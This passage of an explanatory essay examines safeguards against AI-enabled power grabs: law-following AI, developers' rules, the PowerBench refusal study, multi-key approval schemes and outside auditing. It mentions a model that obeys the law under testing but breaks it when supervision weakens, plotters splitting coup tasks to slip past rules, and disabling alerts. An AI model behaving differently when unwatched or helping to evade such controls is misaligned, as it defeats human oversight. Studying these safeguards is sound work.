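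Less dramatic abuses are also a concern. Suppose a prison warden punishes a prisoner by withholding medicine, and the prisoner loses his sight. He can sue the warden for violating his rights, but if an AI system ran the prison and gave the same order, there might be nobody he could successfully sue. *Law-Following AI* therefore argues that agencies should have to show that an AI agent reliably follows the law before they give it government power, rather than rely only on punishment afterwards. Under this proposal, the law would impose duties directly on such agents without necessarily granting them rights.

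Developers could instead train AI to follow their own ethics, but they are a small and unrepresentative group. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and many conservatives took this as proof that its developers were imposing their politics. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law is more legitimate than developers' ethics because elected legislators make it and independent judges interpret it.

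This reason applies much less to China, where the party controls both the legislature and the courts. The legislature removed Xi's term limit by the proper procedure, so a law-following AI would have accepted his third term as president. The proposal has a similar weakness in democracies. Executive aggrandizement is usually legal, so a law-following AI would help with each step. Such an AI would be most useful against crimes such as murdering an opponent or ignoring an election result.

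Somebody also has to settle disagreements about what the law is. *Law-Following AI* would let agents take some legal risks and consult human lawyers in difficult cases. But if those lawyers worked for the president, he could get most of what he wanted through a favourable opinion. An agent would need to give more weight to courts than to the government's own lawyers, and to wait for a ruling before taking any irreversible step.

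In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds existing legal models for an entity that has duties without being a full legal person, but doubts that developers can make an AI system keep obeying the law. An agent might follow the law during testing and break it when supervision weakens.

### Developers' rules and what models do

Some companies have already published rules against helping people seize power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes Anthropic's instruction that its Claude models refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. But OpenAI does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. *Our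 approach to the Model Spec* explains that this would make the company the judge of morality for everyone.

To follow such rules, a model must also recognise when they apply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude usually cannot check who is giving it instructions or why. A plotter could divide the work into many ordinary tasks, such as drafting an order or scheduling troop transport, and claim that a court had approved them.

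*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help people gain power over others. It tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, with 576 requests. The models refused 3.1% of requests when the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% when the user wanted to reduce another party's power, and 23.6% when the user wanted to take that power for himself. They refused 41.3% when the user wanted to take power from a whole society.

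Many of the requests could have had legitimate purposes, such as winning a promotion or a licence that a competitor held, and none specified illegal methods, so a low refusal rate is not necessarily a failure. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed the answers. Even so, the 41.3% refusal rate is less than half the 88% that a single AI system would need to match 20 independent officials in the earlier example.

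Martorell and colleagues detected no clear effect of the developer's country on how often models refused requests, but average refusal rates for individual models ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. These averages include a control set of requests unrelated to power. A would-be dictator could therefore look for a compliant model, and buyers concerned about this would need to test each model rather than rely on its country of origin.

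The larger weakness is that the company that writes the rules can change them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi notes that Anthropic does not specify who is in charge of amending its rules or who must approve a change. He accepts that it is too early to make amendments difficult, since the document will need many corrections. But telling Claude to refuse Anthropic's own requests is a weak limit on the company's leaders if they can delete that instruction and train a new model. Lawfare similarly warns against treating Claude as a good person, because the real power lies with the company that builds, configures and sells it.

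In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) presents the future as a choice about whether a small group will hold the power that AI creates. That is welcome from the head of a leading developer, but it is a statement of intent, and the argument against relying on a leader's character applies to him too.

### More than one key

A stronger limit would make dangerous uses of AI impossible without several people's approval. Forethought recommends that no individual control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need approval from several senior officials, and judges could perhaps veto them.

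Suppose five people hold digital keys to a military AI system. Each independently has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order and a 95% chance of approving a legitimate one. The rule for combining their votes greatly affects how likely each kind of order is to go through.

| Rule | Illegal order goes ahead | Legitimate order goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 20% | 95% |
| Any three of the five must approve | 6% | 99.9% |
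| All five must approve | 0.03% | 77% |
| Any three must approve, but two always obey the leader | 49% | Almost 100% |
| Any three must approve, but three always obey the leader | 100% | 100% |

Requiring approval from three of five keyholders is safer than trusting one person and copes better with absence or error. Requiring all five would block nearly a quarter of legitimate orders, which could be disastrous in a war. But the protection disappears if the leader can choose the keyholders. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss most civilian officials who refused to approve an order, so some keyholders would have to come from outside the executive branch.

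Nuclear weapons provide a warning that armed forces readily accept shared control for everyone except the person at the top. American launch crews work in pairs so that no junior officer can fire a missile alone, but no such rule applies to the president. A rare exception was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Forethought mentions as a model for sharing decisions between countries. The United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain consented before the bombing of Japan. But the Americans had the bombs, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

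American judges already share some control over surveillance. Since 1978 a special court has had to approve much of the government's spying on people inside the country. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush ordered the National Security Agency to monitor some communications without the court's approval, and the agency complied. The public learned of it only in December 2005. Bypassing the court would have been much harder if the system had needed a judge's key to run. Bush argued that his powers as commander-in-chief allowed the programme, and a later president could use the same argument against a law that required such keys.

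### Outside inspection

Shared keys are of little use if the system secretly obeys somebody else. Forethought proposes giving independent auditors access to a model's training data and the code that produced it. Developers would also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short string calculated from all its weights, and store copies in several places. If anyone changed the model, the fingerprint would no longer match. The fingerprint cannot show whether the original model secretly obeyed somebody else, so auditors would also have to examine its training.

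Inspectors would also need to see how people used the system. Developers could keep logs of unusual requests, and set up models to alert several outside bodies if someone asked for help with a coup. But a model might mistake a military exercise for a coup and report innocent officers, so human investigators would need to examine each report before anyone acted on it. The alerts could also fail, because a real plotter would try to disable them first.

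The choice of inspectors matters as much as their access. Forethought suggests sharing sensitive information with company employees, executive officials, expert bodies and legislators from every major party. Publishing everything would protect better against a coup but could help terrorists or foreign armies. Using several inspectors with different employers would reduce both risks, as long as no single leader could appoint or dismiss them all.

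### Whom could these limits bind?

Forethought admits that a head of state with enough support could remove many of these safeguards. It argues that they would still help, because some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and because other powerful people would lose influence if the safeguards were removed.

| Safeguard | American president | Chinese general secretary | Head of an AI company |
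|---|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law | Partly, if courts have the final word on what the law is | Hardly, because the party controls the law | Yes, if it also covers models the company uses internally |
| Developers' published rules | Only while he lacks a more compliant supplier | No, because officials can demand changes | Only if he cannot rewrite them alone |
| Approval by several people | Yes, if he cannot replace enough of them | Only if other leaders regain the power to refuse him | Yes, if outsiders hold some of the keys |
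| Outside inspection | Yes, if Congress and the courts can use the results | Only through a treaty, and then only partly | Yes |

Congress has its best opportunity to bind a president before the armed forces depend on advanced AI, because afterwards he could argue that changing a system already in use would endanger the country. Congress could refuse to fund any system that one person can command alone. Trump could veto a separate law containing that restriction, but the armed forces need new money every year, and vetoing a defence budget that included it would also block funding for much else.

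Nobody in China could impose a similar condition on Xi. He might accept shared keys for his generals as protection against a disloyal commander or a hacker, but he would have good reason to keep a master key for himself. Foreign inspectors could perhaps verify limits on the number of autonomous weapons or on the computers that run them, but it would be much harder to check whose orders the weapons obeyed.

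A succession might offer a better opportunity to limit the leader's power. When Mao died, many senior officials had suffered in his purges, so they had a personal interest in limiting the next leader. Xi's successors may feel the same, especially before any of them knows who will win. Any limits they agreed on would need protection from the winner, which the retirement norms and term limit never had.

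Company heads are the easiest to constrain, because governments can regulate them and courts can enforce the rules. Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of training, that several people review all the code, and that security rules apply even to the most senior executives. But if officials loyal to the president held the only keys outside the company, every limit on a company head would give the president more control over AI. To avoid this, Congress, the states or independent auditors would have to hold some of the keys and inspection rights.
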